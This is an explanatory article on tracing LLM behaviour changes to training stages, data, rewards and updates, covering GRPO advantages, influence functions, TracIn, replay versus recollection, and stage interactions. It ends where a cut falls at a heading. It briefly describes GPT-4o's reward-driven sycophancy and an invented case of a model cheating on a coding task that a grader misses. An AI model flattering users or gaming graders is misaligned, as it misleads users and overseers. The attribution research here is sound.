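# Tracing behaviour changes to their causes in reinforcement learning and multi-stage training

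## Training in stages and what it means to trace a behaviour

Tracing a behaviour in a language model means finding the part of its training that produced it. Developers train these models in a sequence of stages, each with its own data and objective. Suppose a company puts a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT, in which the model learns to imitate given responses), then direct preference optimisation (DPO, training on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response), then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and an algorithm reinforces the ones that score well. After release, users notice that the model keeps mentioning goblins, as some of OpenAI's models did. Nobody at the company knows which stage caused this. The SFT responses might mention goblins too often, or the reward might favour playful metaphors. The model may also have mentioned goblins very rarely before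 any of these stages, and one of them then made the behaviour common.

Comparing a model only before and after all this training can hide changes that happened in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the Allen Institute for AI's open models after every stage. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an automatic judge rates chat answers, the largest reasoning model scored 69.1 after SFT, 78.6 after DPO and 74.2 after reinforcement learning. After a longer run of reinforcement learning, it scored 69.1 again. Anyone who compared only the SFT model with the last one would see no change, though DPO had added more than nine points and reinforcement learning had removed them. Repeat runs of this test have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so noise is an unlikely explanation. A behaviour shift is a change, measured between two points in training, in how often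 a model does something. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one such point.

### Who writes the data

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, largely from crawled sources. People wrote most of this kind of text without any model in mind. In the later part of base training, however, the Olmo developers mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for the stages that followed. A habit that looks like a product of fine-tuning can therefore have begun during base training.

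Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, attach a response to each, and train the model to reproduce the response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The SFT set for Olmo 3's reasoning models has about 2.3 million prompts, and two models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the responses. If the trained model has a verbal tic, it may well have picked it up from one of the models that wrote its training responses.

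DPO needs two responses per prompt. For the same reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a much weaker Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, so the model in training wrote neither. Other developers include responses from their own model. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built pairs from judgments comparing their SFT checkpoint's responses with those of other models. But that checkpoint is a frozen earlier copy of the model in training, and the pairs are complete before DPO makes its first update.

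The Olmo 3 team also found that the content of a training item does not by itself determine its effect. Further SFT on reasoning generated by Qwen3 32B made their SFT model worse, but DPO that paired such reasoning with even worse responses improved it. Someone looking for the data behind a behaviour shift could not tell these two cases apart by reading the texts without considering the training objective.

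In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates its own training data. The developers supply prompts (about 105,000 for Olmo 3's reasoning models) and graders, such as a program that checks mathematical answers or a second language model that rates chat replies. The model generates responses, the graders score them, and the algorithm uses the scores to update the model's parameters. The updated model then generates the next responses. A rollout is one such response, or one whole episode if the task has many steps.

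This matters more as training goes on. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares two versions of a simple method that samples responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. One version sampled from the frozen SFT model throughout, while the online version sampled from the current model. They performed about equally well early on, but the online version later performed clearly better. The paper's explanation is that the current model had by then moved away from the SFT model, so its responses differed substantially from the SFT model's. By the end of a long run, the model has therefore trained on texts that did not exist when the run began and that a slightly different run would never have produced.

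Developers also choose the order of the stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO, with a final alignment stage after both. One line of Olmo 3 goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Attributing a behaviour to reinforcement learning can mean rather different things in these three cases.

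### How hard one rollout pushes

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or a variant of it. The current model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and a grader gives each one a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

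Here $r_i$ is the reward of the response, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group, and $G$ is the size of the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of larger magnitude has a larger effect.

Suppose one response in a group of four is right and three are wrong, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. These figures use the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides by $G$ in the variance and adds a tiny constant to the denominator of the advantage. If all four responses get the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage.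 *RePO* (2025) notes that this is a common problem with prompts that are much too easy or much too hard.

So a rollout's advantage depends on the other responses in its group. In a group of four, a right answer gets 1.73 if the other three are wrong. The same answer gets 0.58 if two of the others are right, and 0 if all three are. The advantage can be larger in bigger groups. A lone success among 64 responses gets about 7.9, against 1.0 when half the group succeeds. Ettinger and colleagues regard this as a bias. They don't divide by the standard deviation, and they replace groups whose rewards are all identical with other groups. The lone success in the group of four then gets 0.75, which still depends on the other responses through the group's mean.

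### Two senses of credit assignment

The basic form of GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response. If only one of 64 attempts at a proof succeeds, and that attempt mentions a goblin in its second line, the algorithm reinforces the mention of the goblin along with the step that solved the problem. The difficulty of telling these apart is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and describes it as learning how much an action influenced a later outcome. For example, an agent that wins a game after a hundred moves has to learn which moves mattered. *DeepSeekMath* also tried to address this problem in mathematics by giving a separate reward for each step of the reasoning.

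People also use the same phrase for the problem discussed here, which is finding the training input that caused a model's current behaviour. The outcome to explain is a property of the trained model rather than a reward at the end of an episode, and the candidate causes are the things that went into training it. The two problems are related, since spreading a reward carelessly over all tokens is one way that odd habits get in. But a developer with a perfect solution to Minsky's problem would still not know whether the goblins came from the SFT data.

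For that developer the problem divides into four questions: which stage, which data, which reward signal and which update.

The stage is the coarsest of these, and checkpoints make it easy to get a first answer. Lambert and colleagues report that their Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an average safety score of 93.1 after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, so most of the fall came with DPO. Their model with 405 billion parameters fell from 87.7 to 85.5 with DPO, then rose to 86.7 with reinforcement learning, so the effect of reinforcement learning differed between two sizes trained with the same recipe. Knowing the stage at which a score fell also doesn't explain why it fell. The preference data for Tülu 3 contain about 354,000 instances, and finding out which of them lowered the score, or whether any small set did, takes further work.

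In reinforcement learning, the reward signal is another possible cause of a behaviour change. OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the model's behaviour. In April 2025 an update made its model GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning eager to please and to agree. Among other changes, the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal. If that is right, the cause was partly the signals' relative weights, which a search for a single bad signal would have missed.

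The last question is which update within a stage caused the change. Olmo 3's developers first released their largest reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300 steps on the same set of prompts. During the continuation, the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Because the stage and the prompts stayed the same, a full explanation of these gains would have to include what happened in the later steps that had not happened in the earlier ones.

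### A cause as the difference between two trainings

All four questions need a definition of cause, and the usual one is counterfactual. An input caused a behaviour to the extent that the model would have behaved differently without it. For a single training item this is the leave-one-out effect. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, write it as

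$$\text{LOO}(z) = \ell(\mathcal{A}(D), q) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{z\}), q)$$

where $D$ is the training data, $z$ the item, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\ell$ the loss on some test text $q$. The loss is low when the model finds the text likely. If $q$ is a sentence about goblins, and the loss on it is 2.1 after normal training and 2.4 after training without $z$, then the effect is −0.3: the item made the goblin sentence likelier. The same subtraction works for a whole stage or a reward signal in place of $z$, and for any measure of behaviour in place of the loss.

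The definition is incomplete for reinforcement learning, because one must also decide whether the rollouts after the removed one stay the same (replay) or the changed model generates new ones (recollection).

Even without that complication, nobody can compute leave-one-out effects exactly at scale, because each one requires retraining the model. Post-training for the largest Olmo 3 took about nine days, including the search for good settings, and the SFT stage alone has over two million items. Data attribution methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient lists how fast, and in which direction, a loss changes as each parameter is increased slightly.

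An influence function estimates what would happen to the finished model if the item dropped out of its training loss:

$$F(z, q) = \nabla \ell(\theta, q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the final parameters, and the two $\nabla \ell$ terms are the loss gradients for the test text $q$ and the training item. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around $\theta$. Multiplying the training item's gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives the approximate shift in the parameters if the item were removed. Multiplying that shift by the test text's gradient gives the approximate change in loss on $q$. A positive value means that removal would raise the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the leave-one-out formula above.

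The derivation assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is true when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point) and training runs until it settles there. Language models meet neither condition. They often see each pretraining item only once, then pass through stages that stop well before convergence. Wang and colleagues note that the formula uses only the final parameters, so two copies of one text get the same score even if the model saw one at the very start of training and the other at the very end. This is a flaw in a tool meant to identify which update caused a change. Their measurements on a 410-million-parameter model indicate that timing matters a good deal. Data had a high influence in a brief opening phase, little for a long time after that, and a growing influence towards the end.

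TracIn follows the training run itself. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, give the formula as

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{j:\, z \in B_j} \eta_j \, \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_j, z)$$

The sum runs over the steps $j$ whose batch $B_j$ contained the item, $\eta_j$ is the learning rate, and $f$ is the quantity to explain, for example the loss on the goblin sentence. A training step subtracts $\eta_j$ times the gradient of the item's loss from the parameters. To a first approximation, this lowers $f$ by $\eta_j$ times the inner product of that gradient with the gradient of $f$. In a two-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1 and gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1), the inner product is 5 and the predicted fall is 0.5. If the two gradients are at right angles, the item gets no credit for that step.

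TracIn adds up immediate effects and leaves out what later steps do to an earlier change. Wang and colleagues describe how an early text about quantum computing can lose much of its influence on the final model if many similar texts follow, but keeps it if none do. Hu and colleagues raise a further objection for online reinforcement learning, where a rollout also affects which data the model will collect next. Methods built for a fixed dataset leave out this effect entirely. One cannot simply extend the gradient to include it, because drawing a random sample is not a differentiable operation.

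With estimates that rest on such assumptions, the natural check is to retrain and look. The standard form of this check is the linear datamodeling score. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter draws $M$ random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each of them $R$ times with different random seeds. For every subset there is then a measured result, the average output of the retrained models on a test item $q$, and a prediction, the sum of the attribution scores of the items in the subset. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) formulates it,

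$$\text{LDS}_q = \rho\left( \big(v_q(S_j)\big)_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i(q)\Big)_{j=1}^{M} \right)$$

with $v_q(S_j)$ for the measured result on subset $S_j$, $\tau_i(q)$ for the score of item $i$, and $\rho$ for the Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings. A score of 1 means that the method put all subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance. The final figure is an average over many test items.

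This is a real test against causes, but two training runs on the same subset differ by chance, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that this noise lowers the score towards zero. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the measured value is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of the seed noise to the real variation between subsets and $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. For a small image classifier they estimate $\lambda$ at 3.43, so even a flawless attribution method would score only about 0.77 with five seeds per subset, and below 0.5 with one. For the small language model GPT-2 the ratio is 0.39, and five seeds lower the score only slightly. They also show how to estimate the noise from as few as two seeds and correct for it, which reproduces a five-seed score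 with two to five times fewer retrainings.

A good score on this test also does not establish that the individual attribution scores are right. The test adds them up, and *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that individual scores do not capture all joint effects. If two SFT examples each suffice to teach the goblin habit, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, though removing both would end the habit. The test also requires many retrainings ($M$ times $R$). Vary and colleagues note that this much computation limits the evaluation to small scales, and the largest language model in their own tests is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

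## Why one rollout is hard to credit: the theory

Removing one rollout from an online reinforcement learning run changes the model slightly, which may change every response it writes afterwards. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) works out how this affects the idea of credit. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and it covers any learner whose later data depend on what it has already learned.

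Rege assigns credit to an occurrence, meaning one rollout at one point in one run, rather than to a text, because timing matters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the influence of one sample on another can change sign as a network learns, and reports such shifts in a toy model. To remove an occurrence, Rege sets its weight in the update to zero. The model still produces the rollout and the grader still scores it, but the model learns nothing from it.

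### Replay and recollection

The run can then continue either by replay, which reuses the original run's later data, or by recollection, which trains on new data that the changed model generates.

Suppose a model has a verbal tic in 10% of its responses. One rollout with the tic earns a high reward, and the update raises the rate to 20%. In the next batch of 10 rollouts, an average of 2 will have the tic. Each of these adds another 5 percentage points, so the run ends at 30% on average.

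In replay, the model skips the first update and stays at 10%, but it still trains on the original second batch, which contains 2 tics. It ends at 20%, so the first rollout gets 10 points of credit. In recollection, the model at 10% generates a new second batch, which contains 1 tic on average. It ends at 15%, so the first rollout gets 15 points. The extra 5 points come from a tic in the original second batch that the model would not have produced without the first rollout.

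A developer needs the second figure to know whether the tic would have become as common without that rollout. Replay measures only how much the one update contributed, given the data that happened to follow it.

Sampling is random, so recollection can have many outcomes. Rege therefore fixes everything up to and including the rollout and averages over what could happen afterwards. Fixing the later data too would turn recollection back into replay. If the rollout itself were also left to chance, the result would average over many possible rollouts at that step instead of describing the one that occurred.

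Write $h$ for the history up to and including the rollout, $c$ for a continuation (all later rollouts and their rewards), and $F(h,c)$ for the behaviour of the final model after that continuation. Rege's decomposition is then

$$I^{\text{int}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[I^{\text{rep}} \mid h\big] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F(h,c)$$

The left side is the full influence of the rollout, with recollection: the rate at which the expected final behaviour changes as the rollout's weight in the update increases slightly. The first term on the right is the replay influence, averaged over the continuations of the normal run. The second term is a sum that corrects for the shift in future data, where $\dot{Q}(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of the continuation $c$ changes as the weight increases.

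The formula follows from the product rule, because an expected result is a sum of probabilities times outcomes and the rollout affects both. The same split works when the rollout is removed completely, with differences in place of rates of change, provided the correction uses the outcomes of the model that skipped the update. For the tic, replay accounts for 10 of the 15 points and the correction for the other 5.

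The correction is zero if the rollout has no effect on which data come next, or if all continuations lead to the same final behaviour. It is large if the rollout makes some continuations more likely and those lead to quite different final behaviour. So replay is enough for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DPO on data that the developers fixed in advance, as long as no later stage samples from the model. If online reinforcement learning follows, even an ordinary SFT example needs the correction, because it changes the model that will generate the rollouts.

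### When the two answers have opposite signs

In the tic example, replay gives too little credit but gets the direction right. It can also get the direction wrong. In a second invented example, the grader misses a rollout in which the model cheats on a coding task, and that rollout raises the rate of cheating from 1% to 5%. The next batch has 100 rollouts, the grader now detects every cheat, and each detected cheat halves the rate. At 5%, the expected number of cheats is 5, so the rate halves five times and the run ends at 0.16%.

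With replay, the model without the first rollout starts the batch at 1%, trains on the same 5 detected cheats, and ends at 0.03%, so the rollout appears to have increased cheating. With recollection, the model at 1% produces only 1 cheat, which halves the rate once, and it ends at 0.5%. By this measure the rollout reduced cheating, because it made the model cheat more often during the batch, so more cheats were detected and training lowered the rate further.

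Expected counts are a simplification here, since the average of repeated halvings differs from the halving of an average. If one averages over the random number of cheats, with independent rollouts, the run ends at about 0.40% with the first rollout. Without it, the figures are 0.08% under replay and 0.61% under recollection. The gap is smaller but the signs still disagree. (For the tic, where the effects simply add, expected counts give the exact average.)

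Rege proves that a disagreement of this kind can occur in a very small setting, a two-armed bandit with two rounds. A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The learner's state is the probability of picking the better arm, and the update rule is

$$\text{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \text{logit}(p_t) + \eta\, w\, R \left( \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{better arm}\}}{p_t} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{worse arm}\}}{1-p_t} \right)$$

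where $p_t$ is that probability, $\text{logit}(p)$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ the weight of the round and $R$ the reward, which is 0 or 1. Each indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the learner picked that arm and 0 otherwise.

The explanation in the paper's main text doesn't match this rule. In that explanation, the learner picks the worse arm and gets a reward of zero, which pushes it towards the better arm in the next round. But the update multiplies everything by $R$, so a reward of zero changes nothing, whatever its weight, and both kinds of influence would be exactly zero.

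The proof in the appendix uses a different case. The learner picks the better arm and gets a reward of 1, which raises its probability of picking that arm from 25% to 50%. The second round has a learning rate above 1, and the worse arm gives a reward almost as often as the better one. The rule divides each step by the probability of the chosen arm, so a less likely choice produces a bigger step. At a learning rate of 2, if the better arm gives a reward in the second round, a learner that starts the round at 50% rises to 98.2%, while one that starts at 60% rises only to 97.7%. If the worse arm gives the reward instead, they fall to 1.8% and 1.0%. In both cases the learner that starts higher finishes lower, so replaying a fixed second round makes the first reward look harmful.

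With recollection, however, the learner at 60% also picks the better arm more often. If both arms pay every time, it finishes at about 59% on average, compared with 50% for the other learner, so the first reward helped. An early success leads to more successes, which is nearly the opposite of the self-correction in the main text.

The theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on the verbal account. Self-correction can reverse the sign under other update rules, as it does in the cheating example. This could happen under GRPO, where a response with a reward of zero gets a negative advantage if others in its group succeeded, so the model does learn from it. The verbal account is wrong about the bandit, but it may be the more relevant one for language models.

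### What a training log can settle

Rege shows that replays are not enough, in general, to recover the correction, even for someone who has the result of every possible replay and knows how probable each continuation was in the normal run.

The proof needs only one random event after the rollout, which works like a coin flip. The final behaviour is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, regardless of what the model was like before the flip. In the normal run the coin is fair. If the weight of the rollout changes by $\epsilon$, the probability of heads becomes $\sigma(\gamma\epsilon)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\gamma$ is a constant of the environment. The full influence is $\gamma/4$, which is 1 in an environment with $\gamma = 4$ and −1 in one with $\gamma = -4$. Every replay holds the flip fixed and so shows no influence, and the normal run has a fair coin in both environments,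 so the replays and the normal run together cannot distinguish the two.

The missing information is how the data would respond to a different model. The same problem arises in performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change what they predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that computing the gradient of such a model's real-world loss requires knowing how the data distribution depends on the model. One remedy it covers is to vary the model slightly and observe the result. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) splits the gradient into a standard part and an indirect part due to the shift in data, much as Rege does. It then estimates the indirect part separately.

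The corresponding remedy in reinforcement learning is to go back to the checkpoint before the rollout, skip its contribution to the update, and continue the run. Measuring the rollout's effect this way takes many runs because the results vary by chance. In the tic example, the true effect is 15 points, but the number of tics in the second batch varies, so the difference between one run with the rollout and one without it has a standard deviation of about 8 points. Getting the standard error down to 1 point would take about 60 pairs of runs, for a single rollout with an unrealistically large effect.

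Logs from the normal run are enough in an important class of cases that Rege calls action-only, where the model can affect the future only through the actions it takes. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the action is the response, and the reward is the grade. The choice of prompts and the grades can depend on anything in the log so far, but they can depend on the model's parameters only through that log.

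In this class one can reweight the continuations of the normal run. Each one gets the weight

$$\Lambda(c) = \prod_{s} \frac{\pi_{\text{without}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{with}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

which is the probability of its responses $a_s$ to the prompts $x_s$ under the model without the rollout, divided by their probability under the actual model. The probabilities of the prompts and grades are the same in both cases and cancel out. For the tic, a second batch with 2 tics in 10 rollouts gets a weight of (0.1/0.2)² × (0.9/0.8)⁸, or about 0.64, and a batch with no tics gets about 3.2. To get the expected result without the rollout, one replays each continuation with the first update removed, multiplies the outcome by the weight, and averages. That yields the 15% of recollection without generating any new data.

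This requires overlap, which means that any continuation the changed model could produce must also have been possible for the actual one. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so overlap holds in theory, but not if the developers restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. The developers must also know the update rule and the model's probabilities, and be able to evaluate the behaviour of any final model the calculation produces.

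The result is of limited practical use because it concerns the whole distribution of continuations, and a real training run supplies only one. To use the formula, a developer would have to repeat the rest of the run many times, though the same repeats could serve for every rollout in the batch just before them. The weights also become unmanageable as the run gets longer. By a standard approximation, with tic rates of 10% and 20%, it takes about 1.8 logged continuations to match one fresh one if each continuation has 10 rollouts, and about 430 if each has 100. Most single rollouts change the model far less than this, but most runs are also much longer.

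### Small steps and short windows

Replay can also be good enough when the learning rate is small. Rege shows that in the two-armed bandit, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the rate is small and each arm's probability stays above some minimum $c$. The influence itself typically shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate, so for small enough steps the gap is negligible by comparison, and replay and recollection agree on the influence's sign. Intuitively, a small step changes the model only a little, and later training feeds only a little of the resulting change in behaviour back into the model.

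With a constant learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ rounds left after the rollout, the bound in the appendix comes to

$$|\text{gap}| \le \frac{L_F\, n^2\, \eta^2}{16\, c^3}$$

where $L_F$ limits how steeply the measured behaviour can change with the policy. The $n^2$ matters, because developers who lower the learning rate usually train for more steps. Halving the rate and doubling the number of rounds leaves the bound where it was. Take $\eta = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$ and $L_F = 1$. The replay influence can then be at most 0.025, and with only two rounds left the bound on the gap has already reached 0.025. After that it no longer guarantees that the signs agree. The true gap may be much smaller, since this is a worst case, but the theorem gives little reassurance about a run of two thousand steps, and Rege proves it only for the bandit.

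Measurements are therefore needed, and a few exist. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call the route through later parameter updates the optimisation effect and the route through later data the sampling effect. They found the sampling effect small over two rounds of simulated control tasks, but warn that this may not hold universally.

Between replay and full recollection, Rege defines a series of compromises. In a depth-$L$ truncation, the changed model influences which data come next for $L$ rounds. After that, the data come from the distribution of the normal run, while the changed model keeps training on them until the end. $L = 0$ is replay, averaged over the continuations of the normal run, and $L$ equal to all remaining rounds is full recollection. The error is exactly the sum of the corrections from the rounds beyond $L$, and Rege bounds it by

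$$B \sum_{s=t+L+1}^{T} S_s\, \Delta_s \prod_{u=t+1}^{s-1} \rho_u$$

Here $t$ is the round of the rollout and $T$ is the last round. $B$ bounds how far the rollout's own update can move the parameters, and $\rho_u$ is the largest factor by which the update in round $u$ can multiply an existing difference between the two models. $S_s$ measures how strongly the data in round $s$ depend on the parameters, and $\Delta_s$ measures how much the expected final result varies with what happens in that round.

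The number of rounds of recollection needed depends mostly on $\rho$. If every update halves the existing difference and the other factors stay constant, three rounds leave out about one eighth of the total bound in a long run. If each update shrinks the difference by only a tenth, the same precision takes about 20 rounds. If updates magnify differences, later rounds account for most of the bound and no short window is safe. Hu and colleagues warn that the errors from ignoring the effect on future data may compound exponentially over rounds. Rege's bound allows for such growth when $\rho$ is above 1, and for a gap that levels off when $\rho$ is below 1. Rege doesn't estimate $\rho$ or the other factors for any language model.

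The truncation gives a meaning to what researchers call local attribution. Hu and colleagues score the records in a recent batch of rollouts by their effect on a nearby checkpoint. Rege interprets this as a low-compute substitute for a truncated target with a small $L$, measured at that checkpoint rather than at the end of training. Liu and colleagues point out that the sampling effect within a single batch is zero, because the data already exist when the updates begin. Applying such a score to the final model is an approximation.

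More generally, Rege argues that papers on this subject often seem to disagree about estimates when they are estimating different things. To say what a method estimates, one has to specify what it removes, what happens to the later data, and what it measures at the end, since none of these choices determines the others.

| Work | What it removes | Later data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
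| Wang and colleagues | one item at one training step | stay as they were | the final model |
| Hu and colleagues | one record in a recent batch of rollouts | a short window only | a nearby checkpoint |
| Liu and colleagues | one use of a sample in one update | the changed model generates them | an approximation to the final model's return |
| Rege | one occurrence | the changed model generates them | any measure of the final model |

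The entry for Liu and colleagues describes the effect they define. In practice, they use a version of their estimator that needs less compute but drops the sampling effect, so it falls on the replay side. Rege also mentions work that removes a sample from the dataset. Removing a prompt removes every rollout the model wrote in answer to it, and the effect can be very different from that of any one of those rollouts.

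### Which assumptions language-model training meets

Logs could suffice for a language model only if prompts and rewards respond to the model solely through what it has written. The simplest setups meet this condition. A program that checks mathematical answers stays the same as the model learns, and so does a learned reward model that the developers freeze. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a frozen reward model as the usual arrangement, with a critic that trains along with the model to predict future reward. The critic doesn't violate the condition, because it is part of the update rule and affects how strongly the algorithm reinforces a response, not what reward the response receives.

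Developers can also collect more data during training to improve the reward model, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes. This may still satisfy Rege's condition, which allows grades to depend on the log, if the reward model learns only from responses and labels in the log. Whether it does depends on what removing a rollout means. If the rollout drops out of the model's update but stays in the reward model's training data, the condition holds. If it drops out of both, the grades for later responses change too, and the simple reweighting no longer works. The same question arises with *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), in which a critic that writes feedback for an agent changes together with the agent.

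Some rewards come from the model itself. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several, including majority votes and entropy. A majority vote rewards a response that agrees with most of the model's other answers, so a log of all the answers contains everything needed to compute it. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, which depends directly on its parameters, so an entropy reward strictly falls outside the action-only class. But Rege's impossibility result concerns rewards that depend on the parameters in an unknown way, and here the developer knows the formula. The developer could compute the reward that the changed model would have given to the same response, and treat this calculation as part of the update rule.

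The choice of prompts raises similar issues. Many developers select prompts by the model's current success rate, to avoid those it always or never solves. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) predicts this rate without running the model again, which suggests that earlier results determine the choice. If so, the condition holds. *Actor-Curator* (2026) keeps the reward model fixed and adapts only the selection of problems. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts to the current model and compares this with adapting the grading rubrics. In all these cases, it matters whether the log includes everything that went into the choice. If developers use test questions to pick the next prompts and then discard the model's answers, a later investigator can't know how the choice depended on those answers. Rege shows that logs are not enough when there is this kind of unknown dependence.

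Rege's results also assume a known update rule. The company that ran the training knows its own rule, but common estimators treat each step as plain gradient descent, whereas most developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, report a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores based on plain gradient descent and the true contributions under Adam. Someone who replays a log with the wrong update rule can therefore get even the replay influence badly wrong.

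The theory doesn't settle whether removing a response from a GRPO group should also change the advantages of the others. In the earlier group of four, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, suppose the successful response is removed. If the other advantages stay as they were, the algorithm still pushes against the three failures, at −0.58 each. If it recalculates them for the remaining three, they are all zero and the group contributes nothing. Rege's convention, which leaves the rollout on record and cancels only its own contribution to the update, seems to imply that the advantages stay the same. A developer who asks what would have happened if the model had never found the solution probably means something closer to the recalculation.

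Finally, one has to decide where the run ends. Rege's framework assumes a last round, after which one measures the behaviour, but developers reuse what a model has written. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the model answers new problems after reinforcement learning, a verifier keeps the correct answers, and the model then trains on them with a supervised loss. Companies may also train later models on the outputs of earlier ones. If the verifier checks only correctness, it keeps correct answers that contain a verbal tic. A calculation that stops when reinforcement learning stops would then miss part of the first rewarded tic's effect.

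## Why the effects of successive stages do not add up: the theory

As an invented example, suppose a base model mentions goblins in 2% of its responses. A company trains it in two stages, SFT and then reinforcement learning, and also tries each stage alone:

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 2% | 4% |
| SFT | 10% | 40% |

The full recipe adds 38 percentage points. The stages add 8 and 2 points when used alone, which makes only 10.

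One way to divide up the 38 points is to follow the checkpoints. The rate rose by 8 points during SFT and by 30 during reinforcement learning. Another way is to start from the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning then gets 2 points, and SFT gets 36, because adding it to the recipe raises the rate from 4% to 40%. The second way changes only the order in which the stages are counted, and SFT still comes first in the run that ends at 40%.

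These numbers answer different questions. The company would have avoided 30 points by releasing the SFT model as it was. It would have avoided 36 by skipping SFT and running the same reinforcement learning on the base model. The two figures add up to 66 because both include the interaction, the part of the change that occurs only when both stages are present:

$$40 - 10 - 4 + 2 = 28$$

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a stage's contribution over every possible order of adding the stages. SFT gets (8 + 36)/2 = 22 points and reinforcement learning gets (30 + 2)/2 = 16. These do add up to 38, because each stage receives half of the interaction. They divide responsibility between the stages, but no single change to the recipe would lower the rate by 22 or 16 points, so a developer deciding what to change needs the 36 or the 30.

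Such an interaction could arise because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model produces. If the algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt, a model with a goblin rate of 2% mentions a goblin at least once in about 15% of the groups, and a model with a rate of 10% does so in about 57%. If the grader favours such mentions, SFT that raises the rate from 2% to 10% therefore gives reinforcement learning nearly four times as many groups in which it can reinforce them.

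The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. SFT alone multiplies the rate by five and reinforcement learning alone doubles it, so with no interaction in ratios, the two together would multiply it by ten, to 20%. If the final rate had been 20%, there would still be an interaction of 8 percentage points, because adding the separate effects predicts only 12%.

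Real pipelines seldom produce all four cells. The 2%, 10% and 40% can be measured on ordinary checkpoints, but the 4% requires a separate run of reinforcement learning from the base model. Olmo 3 includes a line of models trained this way, but such a run fills the missing cell only if its prompts, rewards and settings match those of the main run. With three stages there are eight combinations, and one run yields checkpoints for only four. Researchers have to train the others separately, as some have done by leaving out or reordering stages. Shapley values for individual training items require far more combinations, and Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically require expensive retraining.

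### Carrying influence through fine-tuning

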